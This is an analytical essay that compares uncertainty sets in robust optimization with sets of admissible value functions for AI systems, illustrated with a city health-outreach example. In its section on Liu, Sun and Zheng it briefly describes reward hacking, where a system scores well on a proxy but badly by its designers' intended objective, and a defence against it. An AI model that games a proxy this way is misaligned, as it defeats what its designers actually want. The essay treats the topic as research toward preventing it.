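# Parameter uncertainty sets and sets of admissible AI value functions: where the analogy holds and where it fails

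## Uncertainty sets, value functions and the question of size

Robust optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan, build, schedule and invest. It deals with decisions that depend on numbers nobody knows exactly, such as next year's demand or the load a bridge will have to carry. The planner defines a set of possible values for these numbers, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the decision with the best worst-case outcome across that set. One of the field's central questions is how large to make the set.

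The method has an obvious use in artificial intelligence. An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs a way to score outcomes, and its designers are seldom sure which way is right. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that designers should think of advanced AI systems as decision-makers uncertain about human values, and that treating an objective as fully specified leads to systematic misalignment. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) builds on that view. Designers who cannot settle on one way to score outcomes could specify a set of them and have the system choose as a robust planner would. They would then have to choose the size of the set and justify it. Operations researchers have rules for this, but they wrote them for loads, prices and demands, and it is not obvious which rules also apply to values.

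### The protected problem

Call the decision x, the list of possible decisions X, the unknown parameter u, and the resulting score f(x, u). A planner who ignores the uncertainty replaces u with a single best guess, the nominal value, and picks the x with the highest score. A robust planner chooses an uncertainty set U, usually built around the nominal value, and solves

max over x in X of [ min over u in U of f(x, u) ].

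For each decision, the inner part finds the lowest score that any member of U gives it. The outer part picks the decision whose lowest score is highest. This is the protected problem, which *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) calls the robust counterpart.

In much of the engineering literature, the unknown number appears in a constraint (the bridge must not collapse) and the objective is certain. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) point out in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* that a planner with an uncertain objective can move all the uncertainty into the constraints by adding a variable t and maximizing t, subject to the constraint that t is no larger than f(x, u) for every u in U. This matters here because values enter a decision through the objective, while many of the sizing rules come from work on constraints.

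The smallest possible set contains only the nominal value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 1998 paper shows how badly a design based on that set can fail. The example is an arm made of thin elastic bars that must carry a given load at its tip. The aim is to minimize compliance, the energy the arm stores as it bends, because lower compliance means a stiffer arm. The best design for the nominal load has a compliance of 1, but a force one tenth as large applied elsewhere on the arm can raise the compliance above 3,000. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then solved the problem for a set that covered the nominal load and any stray load up to a tenth of its size. The new arm had a compliance of 1.0024 under the nominal load, about a quarter of one percent higher than the original design, and at most 1.003 under the stray loads.

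Similar failures occur in other problems. *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) describes a study of 90 linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) from NETLIB, a standard test collection. In 13 of them, changing the uncertain coefficients by 0.01 percent was enough to make the solution that was optimal for the original coefficients violate some constraint by more than 50 percent. In the worst case, the violation reached 210,000 percent. Protecting against such changes again worsened the objective very little. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) reports that the robust solutions to these problems "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

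Protecting against uncertain data does not always leave the objective nearly unchanged. The 1998 paper suggests that the loss is small because applied problems often have many solutions almost as good as the best one. Solving with nominal data tends to give a solution on the edge of that region, where a small change in the data can be ruinous, while solving the protected problem tends to give one well inside it. Where there are only a few options and they differ a lot, there may be no such interior.

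A set can also be too large. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an investor who splits money between cash and ten risky assets. The portfolio must hold its value for every combination of returns in the uncertainty set. A larger set generally means a lower expected return and a smaller probability of loss. The largest set allows all ten assets to have their worst return in the same month, so the investor can hold only as much in risky assets as the interest on the cash would cover if that happened. Almost all the money then stays in cash, even though such a month may never happen.

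Whether protection was wasted can depend on how good the data were. Bertsimas and colleagues compared three families of uncertainty sets on 300 months of past returns, solving for 200 sizes of each. One family looked overcautious. When they altered each return by up to 2 percent, that family's results barely changed, while every portfolio picked by an exact probabilistic method was worse than at least one of the robust portfolios. They describe this as a single but typical random trial.

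Nemirovski also lists the premise that the decision maker is fully responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the actual data lie inside the set. This limit is sensible in engineering, since nobody designs a footbridge to withstand a meteor strike. It also means that choosing the boundary of the set involves deciding which failures the planner will be responsible for.

### From Soyster to a budget of uncertainty

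The idea goes back to Soyster's four-page technical note, *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). In an ordinary linear program, each activity uses a known bundle of resources. Soyster gave each activity a set of possible bundles and accepted a plan only if total use stayed within the available resources for every combination of bundles. This guards against every coefficient taking its worst value at once, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski later described it as the most conservative version of the approach. By Nemirovski's account, researchers then ignored the field completely for over two decades, until it was "reborn" around 1997.

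The revival was partly about the shape of the set and partly about computing. A set with infinitely many members puts infinitely many constraints on the decision, which often makes the problem impossible to solve in practice. *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, uses an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around the nominal values, which turns a protected linear program into a type of problem that standard methods can handle. An ellipsoid of moderate radius also leaves out the extreme corners where every coefficient takes its worst value at once. Increasing the radius gives more protection but a worse score on the nominal values. Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues developed similar ideas in the same years.

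In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced a more intuitive way to control the size of an uncertainty set. Their set has a budget of uncertainty, written Γ (gamma), which limits how many coefficients in a constraint can differ from their nominal values at once. If a constraint has 20 uncertain coefficients, Γ = 0 means the planner trusts the nominal values, and Γ = 20 gives Soyster's method. Values in between reflect a judgment about how many coefficients will deviate unfavorably at once. Under suitable assumptions, a formula relates Γ to the probability that the constraint fails. The protected problem also remains a linear program. Bertsimas and Sim used the term "price of robustness" for how much worse the protected decision scores on the nominal values than the best unprotected one.

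So computation, as well as belief about the unknown numbers, has shaped the uncertainty sets used in operations research. Computation is much less of a worry for a short list of candidate value functions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that when a planner faces a finite list of possible reward functions and knows how actions lead to outcomes, the worst-case problem is a linear program. Whoever draws up the list will therefore need a reason other than computation to stop adding candidates.

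### Value functions

A value function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. A reward function is the version of it that engineers use to train or steer an AI system. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, use "value function" for something else: the total reward the system can expect from a given state onward.)

Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every score, doesn't change how a value function ranks the options. It also doesn't change how the function ranks gambles, where a gamble's score is the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities. For example, if three plans score 10, 6 and 0, an even chance of the first or the third is worth 5, so the sure 6 is better. If every score is multiplied by ten and then increased by five, the gamble is worth 55 and the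 sure plan 65, so the sure plan is still better. In symbols, if v is a value function and a is greater than zero, then a·v + b is the same value function in other units, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Grand-Clément notes that changing a reward function in this way leaves the best policies as they were. But when a planner compares scores from two different functions, the choice of units can change the decision.

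AI researchers already solve protected problems over reward functions. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the system assumes that the unknown reward function lies in a "prescribed uncertainty set" and seeks the policy that performs best under the worst-case reward function in that set. Someone must first choose the set, which takes a good deal of work.

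*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) addresses reward hacking, where a system scores highly on a stand-in measure, the proxy, but does badly by its designers' intended objective. The method takes the set of all reward functions whose correlation with the proxy equals a chosen number r, measured on the situations that an existing reference policy visits, and trains the system against the worst of them. Solving for the worst case gives an objective that combines the proxy score with a penalty that grows as the system's behavior departs from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 at r = 0.9 and about 3.2 at r = 0.3. In five test environments, the method gave better worst-case results than an earlier technique that also penalizes departures from the reference policy but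 trusts a single proxy.

Here r plays the same role as the radius and Γ in operations research. Liu and colleagues present it as a way to trade off strong protection against fidelity to the proxy. Their guarantee, a lower limit on how much the system improves on the reference policy, assumes that the true reward function is in the set. Neither that assumption nor the value of r follows from the mathematics.

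### The admissible set and an example

The admissible set is the counterpart, for values, of the uncertainty set. It contains the value functions that the designers have not ruled out as acceptable ways to evaluate outcomes. A sizing rule is any procedure for deciding how large either set should be.

Suppose an AI system plans a city's health outreach and chooses from a menu of four plans. Plan E broadly expands services, T targets the residents in the worst health, M mixes the two, and N is no outreach. Three value functions are candidates for the admissible set, and their scores for the plans are made up for illustration.

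| Value function | E (broad) | T (targeted) | M (mixed) | N (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1: total health | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| v2: gain to the worst off | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| v3: freedom from interference | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

In the protected problem, the system chooses the option whose lowest score across the set is highest, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. When the set contains only v1 and v2, the lowest scores are 2 for E, 6 for T, 7 for M and 0 for N, so the system chooses M.

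Another rule, minimax regret, chooses the option whose largest regret across the set is smallest. An option's regret under a value function is the best available score minus the option's score. M's regret is 2 under v1, where the best score is 10, and 3 under v2. The largest regrets are 8 for E, 4 for T, 3 for M and 10 for N, so this rule also chooses M.

The two rules agree partly because of the particular scores in the table. Each value function gives its top plan exactly 10, so regret is always 10 minus the score and the rules cannot disagree on the full menu. They do disagree if E is removed. The best available score under v1 then drops to 8, and the largest regret of T falls to 2 while that of M stays at 3. Minimax regret therefore switches to T, while maximin still chooses M.

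The much stricter unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if every value function in the set does. With v1 and v2, it ranks E, T and M above N but leaves those three unranked against each other, because the two value functions disagree about each pair. A system that follows the rule has incomplete preferences, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. A system that was indifferent between T and M would switch to either one if it were slightly improved, but a system that cannot rank them need not.

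The example assumes that the city must pick a single plan and cannot randomize. This assumption matters because Grand-Clément shows that a worst-case planner sometimes does best by randomizing, and that is true here. Choosing M with probability 0.8 and T with probability 0.2 gives an expected score of 7.6 under both v1 and v2, which is higher than the 7 that M guarantees.

Adding v3 to the set changes the lowest scores to 0, 2, 1 and 0, and maximin now selects T instead of M. Minimax regret also switches to T, with a largest regret of 8. The unanimity rule can no longer rank any pair, not even outreach of any kind against none. The score that the system can guarantee falls from 7 to 2. If v1 is the nominal value function, the price of robustness doubles, from 2 points (E's 10 less M's 8) to 4 (E's 10 less T's 6). Adding this one value function therefore causes large losses compared with the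 quarter of a percent in the arm of elastic bars. But if v3 belonged in the set, leaving it out would also be harmful, because the system would choose M, which scores only 1 out of 10 under v3.

Size here means how far the set extends, and the number of members is a poor measure of it. Adding a fourth value function that averages v1 and v2, with scores of 6, 8, 7.5 and 0, leaves every plan's lowest score unchanged, because the average of two scores is never lower than the lower of the two. The largest regret and the unanimous rankings also stay the same. A designer could add a thousand such blends without changing the decision. Nemirovski proves the general result for linear problems, where adding all the weighted averages of a set's members leaves the protected problem unchanged. By contrast, adding v3, which favors the plan that v1 and v2 both rank last, changes the lowest scores, the largest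 regret and the unanimous rankings.

### Five assumptions behind the sizing rules

Most arguments that operations researchers give for the size of a set depend on some or all of the following assumptions. Researchers rarely need to state them within their own field.

1. A true value exists. Nemirovski treats the untidy coefficients in the test problems as approximations, good to three or four digits, of true coefficients that describe some real device or process. The point of the set is to contain the true one, and a set is too small if it does not.

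2. Data bear on the true value. Engineers can measure a material again, and Bertsimas and colleagues could draw on 300 months of returns. Evidence of this kind is what allows a planner to say how likely the set is to contain the truth, and to shrink the set as more evidence comes in.

3. The members of the set share a unit. The compliance of an arm under one load and its compliance under another are both amounts of energy, so it makes sense to ask which is worse. The inner minimum in the protected problem compares scores across members in just this way.

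4. The decision leaves the set as it was. In the protected problem the planner fixes U first and then searches over x. The loads that a bridge may have to carry do not depend on which bars the engineer thickens. Even errors in carrying out a decision fit the pattern, because Nemirovski can rewrite them as errors in fixed coefficients.

5. The worst case comes from a nature without aims. Grand-Clément describes the worst-case problem as a game against an adversary who picks the parameters, which is a useful way to do the mathematics. Nobody supposes that the wind looks for the weakest bar, or that market returns respond to the investor's choice of Γ. The assumption would fail if the people who supply the parameters also stood to gain from the decision.

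## Deciding what the set of value functions stands for

Designers cannot check the first of those assumptions, that a true value exists, by inspecting the set. Suppose the city's health department has put only v1 (total health) and v2 (gain to the worst off) in its admissible set. The staff might believe that one of these is the right way to judge outreach but not yet know which. They might believe that both matter and that nothing determines how to weigh one against the other. Or half the staff might hold v1 and half v2. The table of scores is the same in all three cases, but what would make the set too small differs in each.

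### Ignorance of one true value function

Russell's proposal for uncertain AI systems belongs to the first case. In the assistance approach he and his colleagues developed, a person and a machine share one reward function, which only the person knows. The machine assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and updates the probabilities as it observes the person's behavior. The approach assumes that the person has a reward function to be learned, so only the machine is uncertain.

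Preference robust optimization, a branch of operations research, takes much the same approach without the probabilities. The planner looks for the decision that does best under the worst utility function consistent with what they know about someone's preferences. In *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022) start from all functions with certain general properties. For example, more of a good thing must never lower the score, and a mix of two prospects must score at least as well as the worse of them. They then discard any function that contradicts the person's answers about which of two prospects is better (a later section covers how to ask), and assume that the person's true function is among those left.

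A function that scores every prospect can compare any two of them, so the person in this model has complete preferences, but the planner has not fully discovered them. Wu and colleagues distinguish this problem from the "incomplete preferences" that economists study, where the person is unable to choose, and they set that case aside.

Here a set is too small if the truth lies outside it, which can happen even to a wide set if all its members have the same form. In one of their examples, a hypothetical customer judges phones on nine features, and the customer's true function scores one phone at 1.980 and another at 1.970. An analyst assumes a standard form of utility function, estimates its single parameter at 0.821, and gets 1.723 for the first phone and 1.724 for the second, and so recommends the wrong one. Allowing a range of values for that parameter would not bring the true function into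 the set, because the true function has a different form.

Adding value functions to the set, by contrast, can never remove the true one. It may lower the score the system can guarantee, but it is a precaution in the engineer's sense, and we can meaningfully ask how large that precaution should be.

### Values that leave options unranked

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects ignorance as the general explanation of hard choices. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) describes a diner who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. As with T and M earlier, a slight improvement shows that this is not a tie. The diner may well find the pie with whipped cream better than the plain pie but still no better than the sorbet.

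The weak point is the diner's judgment that neither dessert is tastier. Someone who was merely unsure of the exact scores would also not change their judgment if a little cream were added. Chang replies that the diner is the authority on what tastes better to them right now, so there is little for them to be ignorant of. In other cases, she argues, people can be practically certain that neither option is better, just as someone on the way to work can be certain enough that the kitchen light is off that they don't turn back to check. This is a good reply for desserts but less convincing for the city, since nobody has such authority over whether total health outweighs the health of the worst off. Someone who believes in one true value function could therefore accept everything Chang says about the pie without accepting the same conclusion about the city.

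Chang says such options are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good, and distinct from incomparability. A set of value functions cannot distinguish parity from incomparability, because both appear as a pair of options on which the members disagree. The practical implication for AI is similar. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts the values involved, and doing so at scale produces misalignment. Chang wants AI systems to recognize hard choices and hand them to people, who can settle them by committing to one of the options.

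The economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness helps to separate this case from ignorance. As Gray summarizes it in *Optimization and Maximization*, incompleteness is tentative when the decision maker has not yet definitively compared the options, and assertive when the decision maker denies that they can be compared. A designer might reasonably wait for some tentative gaps to close, but assertive gaps are part of the view that the set is supposed to represent. Waiting may not be possible in either case, since people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging, as Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

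Isaac Levi, another philosopher, goes further and denies that the members of the set can be true or false. In Levi (2006), *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, they are "permissible" functions, which a person may use to evaluate options. He first argues for this about probabilities and then extends the argument to values. In the city example, if v1 and v2 were rival hypotheses, someone undecided between them could say how likely each was. Suppose the answer is 65 percent for v1 and 35 percent for v2. Averaging the scores with those weights gives 7.2 for E, 7.4 for T and 7.65 for M, a complete ranking with M on top. The person is then committed to a third value function and is no longer undecided between the first two.

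This should worry anyone who describes a conflict of values as a probability distribution over value functions. It is less of a concern for a robust planner, who may think that one of the functions is true without assigning each a probability.

### What the theorem says about size

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004; an earlier version circulated under a pseudonym as Manolo 2002), makes precise the idea that a set of functions can represent incomplete preferences. The paper concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic theorem gives conditions under which a person ranks lotteries by the expected score of a single utility function. The new theorem drops one of those conditions, completeness, which is the ability to rank any two lotteries.

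Two substantive conditions remain. Independence requires that if p is at least as good as q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportions leaves p's mixture at least as good as q's. Continuity requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries that the two sequences approach. For a finite list of outcomes, and for many infinite ones, a transitive preference relation meets both conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

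p is weakly preferred to q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected score of p under u, and "weakly preferred" means at least as good. This is the unanimity rule from the city example, now derived from conditions on preferences instead of assumed. (McCarthy (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, extends the theory with two co-authors to more abstract settings.)

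Different sets of value functions can represent the same preferences. Two sets do so exactly when they generate the same collection of functions by multiplying members by nonnegative numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits. Adding a blend of v1 and v2 to U therefore leaves the preferences unchanged, as before, and so does adding v1 multiplied by a hundred. So the unanimity rule, unlike maximin and minimax regret, does not need a common unit for the value functions.

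For any preferences of this kind, there is also a single function that never reverses a strict preference and gives equal scores to options the person regards as equally good. Adding v1 and v2 produces one, with scores of 12 for E, 16 for T, 15 for M and 0 for N. It correctly ranks all three kinds of outreach above none. But it also ranks T above M and M above E, which the original preferences do not, and nobody could tell from the sum which rankings were in the original preferences. A designer who fits a single reward function to incomplete preferences also risks adding rankings that nobody can distinguish from the original ones.

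If the set represents preferences in this way, its size describes them. Removing v2 from the city's set amounts to claiming that E is better than T, because v1 is then the only member and scores them 10 and 6. If the people the system serves do not accept that comparison, the set is too small. If v3 (freedom from interference) is added, the set no longer ranks outreach above no outreach. If everyone concerned does rank it there, the set is too large and misrepresents their values, even if v3 was added as a precaution. So the set has no equivalent of an engineer's safety margin, where the only objection to a larger set is what must be given up to allow for it.

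A margin can still have a role if designers are unsure which comparisons people endorse. They are then ignorant of the true set, as Wu and colleagues' planner is ignorant of the true function. It would make sense to leave out a doubtful comparison, which keeps the value functions it would have excluded in the set. This margin protects against misreading people, so careful questioning should shrink it, but the gaps in people's own comparisons would remain.

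The independence condition can also be challenged, in a way that affects how large the set should be. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, imagines an urn of black and white balls from which someone has seen fifteen draws, nine of them black. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is worth taking if at least 40 percent of the balls are black. A person might accept it but be undecided about a bet that wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million, even if each extra dollar matters to them as much as the last. Independence rules this out. In Hill's model, preferences are indeterminate when the person's confidence in the relevant beliefs falls short of what the stakes require, so a preference must hold under a larger set of beliefs as the stakes rise. Hill assumes that the utilities are settled. If confidence in values works the same way, the appropriate admissible set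 could be smaller for routine decisions about clinic hours than for closing a hospital, and a designer would need to describe people's preferences at more than one level of stakes.

There is also an argument that the set must not be too small. In a 2019 paper on impossibility theorems in AI value alignment, Peter Eckersley started from results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Philosophers have proved that several principles most people find compelling cannot all hold at once. In the simplest kind of conflict, the principles require A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no assignment of scores can satisfy. Eckersley proposed uncertain objectives instead, such as partial rankings, and proved lower bounds on how much uncertainty the conflicts imply. In the three-way cycle, any ranking that keeps two of the preferences must reverse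 the third. For example, A over B and B over C together imply A over C. A ranking that reverses none must therefore leave at least two of the three pairs open. Avoiding such gaps would mean overruling a principle. The argument will not persuade someone who would rather give up one of the principles, as many philosophers do.

### Beliefs, tastes and an experiment

A person may be unable to rank two plans because they do not know what the plans will do, or because they do not know how much they care about the results. In 2012, Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella called these indecision in beliefs and indecision in tastes. They model pure indecision in beliefs with one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and pure indecision in tastes with one distribution and a set of utility functions. Only indecision in tastes belongs in an admissible set. If the department cannot rank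 E and T because it does not know whether the worst-off residents would answer the door, it needs a survey. Adding a value function would treat missing information as indecision about values.

The two are not always easy to separate. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that removing completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty leaves a set of functions in which an outcome's value can depend on which state of the world occurs. A stronger axiom is needed to obtain a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function.

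Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to measure incompleteness and find out which kind it was. Their 639 main participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $9 if it was not a verb and $11 if it was; another paid $14 if it was not and $2 if it was. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of these two, in two rounds. In one round they had to pick a gamble. In the other they could also rank the gambles the same or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

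Paying people for saying "I don't know" is awkward, because someone has to choose for them. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would use their answers to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and that they would be paid from that gamble. The algorithm ignored any question they said they could not answer, so they had a reason to withhold answers that did not reflect their preferences.

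About 39 percent said at least once that they did not know. They did so in 3.3 of 50 comparisons on average, and no one did so more than 17 times. Beliefs explained little of this. Among people unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent reported a gap, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When the experimenters gave new participants the exact probability, 37 percent still reported a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps came mainly from tastes, which here means attitudes to risk.

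Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for gaps in preferences that participants had not reported. When participants had to choose, they reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated in the other round, and nearly everyone reversed at least one. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often said they did not know, with a correlation of about 0.8. Counting reversals as hidden gaps raises the share of people with incomplete preferences to 98 percent. But people whose choices are partly random would also reverse some preferences, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two explanations with their data.

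The data also can't show whether reflection would close the gaps. A session of 100 comparisons took 35 minutes on average, and nobody returned to a question to reconsider or discuss it. Another part of the study suggests that some gaps can be closed. When the experimenters hid some of the payments behind symbols and awkward arithmetic, 76 percent of a new group said at least once that they did not know. Anyone told the missing amounts could have answered more of those questions. In Sen's terms, "I don't know" mixes tentative with assertive incompleteness, and only the assertive kind contributes to a set's lasting size. The measured size also depends heavily on the method. In the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the share of people who show some indecision ranges from about 10 to 87 percent.

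Where gaps exist, their width can be measured. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure incompleteness in tastes with sure amounts of money. Suppose someone prefers a gamble to any sure payment below $35 and prefers any sure payment above $50 to the gamble, but cannot rank the gamble against payments between those amounts. Their taste incompleteness at that gamble is $15. Incompleteness in beliefs about an event is the corresponding range of probabilities, and a measure of overall incompleteness combines the two. For small gambles, the taste measure is roughly half the variance of the gamble multiplied by the difference in risk aversion between the most and least risk-averse utility functions in the set, so the functions between those two do not affect it.

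Karni and Vierø also define one person's preferences as more incomplete than another's when every comparison that leaves the second person undecided also leaves the first undecided. In a simple investment problem, the investor with more incomplete preferences has a wider range of portfolios they might choose and keeps a given portfolio through larger price changes. An AI system with a larger admissible set might likewise be harder to predict and slower to leave the status quo, if it acts only on unanimous comparisons.

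A version of this measure works for the city without money or a common unit. Compare M with a gamble that delivers E with probability p and no outreach otherwise. Under v2, M is always better. Under v1, M scores 8 and the gamble scores 10p, so M is better until p reaches 0.8. The set therefore leaves the comparison open for p between 0.8 and 1, a gap of 0.2. With v3 added, M is better only when p is above 0.9, which never coincides with v1's condition, and the gap becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. (Counting the pairs that a set leaves unranked is a cruder measure, which comes up later as a sizing rule.)

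### Disagreement among people

The value functions in the set may also belong to different people. Manolo mentions coalitions and social choice as reasons to study incomplete preferences, since a group that follows the unanimity rule will usually leave many pairs unranked. In this case, the set is too small if it leaves someone out, such as the residents who hold v3.

Values do have frequencies in this case, but they differ in kind from the engineer's. If a set of loads covers 95 percent of the conditions a bridge will meet, the risk from the other 5 percent falls on whoever is crossing at the time, whereas a set of value functions that covers 95 percent of residents leaves out the same people every day. Polling can't settle whether they may be left out, because that depends on their standing to be counted. The set can also be too large, because the unanimity rule gives every value function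 in it a veto, including any that nobody holds.

When the set stands for a group of people, the mathematics of the worst case stays the same but its justification changes. Wu and colleagues note that the worst-case function then represents whichever member is least satisfied with the option. Maximin therefore amounts to a principle of fairness, which caution about an unknown fact does not justify. It needs its own defense, and a majority might well object to a rule that always attends to the least satisfied person.

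Levi has a different rule for people who must act together before they have settled their differences. They should treat each person's evaluation as permissible and choose an option that is best under at least one permissible evaluation. In his example, George wants to continue the Iraq War, Tony wants to withdraw immediately, and both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. If only their two evaluations are permissible, the rule forbids the phased withdrawal. It likewise forbids M in the city example, because v1 ranks E first and v2 ranks T first, although both maximin and minimax regret choose M.

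Levi would add all the blends of the two views. These make no difference to the other rules, but they matter here because M is best when v1 has a weight between 0.6 and about 0.71. Levi defends the blends because each preserves every comparison the parties already share, so ruling any out would close a question they have left open. One could object that none of the parties holds a blended view, but M has some merit even by their own standards. It scores the same as a fair coin toss between E and T under v1, where both get 8, and higher under v2, where M gets 7 and the coin toss gets 6. Sen and others favor a weaker rule that forbids an option only if some other option beats it under every member of the set, and that rule allows M without any blends.

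Beliefs and values have to be blended separately. Levi reports a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish that when two people differ over both, no weighted average of their expected scores can be permissible if it must preserve everything they agree on. Levi responds by keeping one set of beliefs and another of values and considering every combination, including one person's beliefs with the other's values. For AI designers, this is one more reason to keep disputes about what a plan will do out of the admissible set.

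### Can realism restore a true value?

Someone who favors the ignorance view can reply that the gaps and disagreements described above are facts about people's present state of mind, and that there may still be a right answer that the set ought to contain. Moral realists would base this on the claim that some statements about value are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Others would appeal to idealized preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they were fully informed and had reflected long enough.

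If so, "too small" has its engineering sense again, and extra members are a precaution. This helps only if the right answer is complete, which neither view guarantees. A realist can believe that two careers or two health plans are truly on a par. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, consider people who give some credence to theories of value that are themselves indeterminate, and argue that the dominant accounts of choice under uncertainty about values cannot be applied to such people. If such a theory is correct, the truth is a set, and a designer who shrinks the admissible set to a single function has gone too far. Idealized preferences might have fewer gaps than actual ones, but Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had seconds to answer, and an experiment of that kind can't show where long reflection would lead. Two people might also reflect perfectly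 well and still reach different preferences.

How well the other assumptions hold depends on the interpretation. Nobody has a record of how often moral theories have turned out to be right, so a realist cannot use one to say that a set contains the truth with 95 percent probability. Such a claim is somewhat easier to support for idealized preferences, because what people say after thinking is at least some evidence of what they would say after thinking more. Realists can more easily defend the assumption that the truth is independent of the decision. A moral truth that holds regardless of opinion will not change when an AI system acts, but a system that influences what people read and discuss could change the conclusions they would reach on reflection.

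A designer who cannot settle these questions can still record why each value function is in the set. If v2 is there because the department does not know whether it is correct, evidence against it is a reason to remove it. If v2 is there because the council will not rank total health against the health of the worst off, it should stay until the council does. If v3 is there because some residents hold it, showing that most people disagree with them is no reason to remove it. Even a realist who is convinced that either v1 or v2 is true still needs a way to judge whether losing 4 points under v1 would be worse than losing 3 under v2, because maximin and minimax regret both depend on such comparisons.

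## Putting value functions on a common scale

Comparing a loss under v1 with a loss under v2 requires knowing what a point is worth under each, and neither value function contains that information. Robust planners in operations research rarely have this problem, because the members of an uncertainty set are usually different inputs to a single scoring formula. A factory owner who does not know next year's demand measures profit in dollars whether demand turns out high or low. The decision with the best worst case would stay the same if the owner counted in cents, which would multiply every profit by 100, or measured profit from last year's level instead of from zero.

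Value functions each have their own unit and zero point. Designers can rewrite any v as a·v + b, with a positive, and nothing obliges them to use the same a and b for every member of the set. Over value functions, the protected problem is therefore

max over x of [ min over i of (a_i·v_i(x) + b_i) ].

The a's and b's can change the choice unless all the a's are equal and all the b's are equal. The table gives each plan's lowest score when the city's set contains only v1 (total health) and v2 (gain to the worst off).

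| Scores used | E (broad) | T (targeted) | M (mixed) | N (none) | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 | M |
| v2 halved | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | T |
| 8 subtracted from v1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −8 | E |

The three rows describe the same two value functions, and maximin picks a different plan in each.

Halving v2 moved the choice to v2's favorite plan, because maximin attends to whichever score is lowest and smaller scores are lowest more often. Minimax regret works the other way. Zero points don't affect it, since regret is a difference between two scores from the same function, but units do. Doubling v2 raises M's largest regret from 3 to 6 while T's stays at 4, so the choice moves to T. A value function thus gains influence under maximin when its positive scores shrink, and under minimax regret when its scores grow. (People who supply the scores may notice this, and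 a later section deals with exaggeration.)

In preference robust optimization, scale can matter even with a single utility function. In one standard model, a person with an uncertain income decides how much cash x to take now, and the model maximizes x plus the expected value of a utility function u applied to what is left. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, point out that u and 100u represent the same preferences but lead to completely different decisions here, because the model adds dollars to utility. They replace x with u(x) so that both terms have the same unit. This is enough for one function, but when the worst case is taken over several, the modeler also has to put the functions on a common scale. One approach that Wu and Xu describe restricts every utility function to the range from 0 to 1.

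### The arbitrary zero in Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an early demonstration in AI, treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not a definition of it. A robot's route has features φ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward function is a list of weights w, so the route scores w·φ. The designer writes a reward function, called the proxy, with a particular training environment in mind. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes this proxy is proportional to exp(β·w·φ̃), where φ̃ is the average features of the behavior that the proxy produces in training and β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. Working backward from the proxy gives a probability distribution over the true weights. If the training environment had no lava,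 weights that penalize lava are about as likely as weights that ignore it, since both would have led to the same behavior there.

The robot then draws a sample of weight lists from this distribution and picks the route whose worst score across the sample is highest, so the sample acts as its admissible set.

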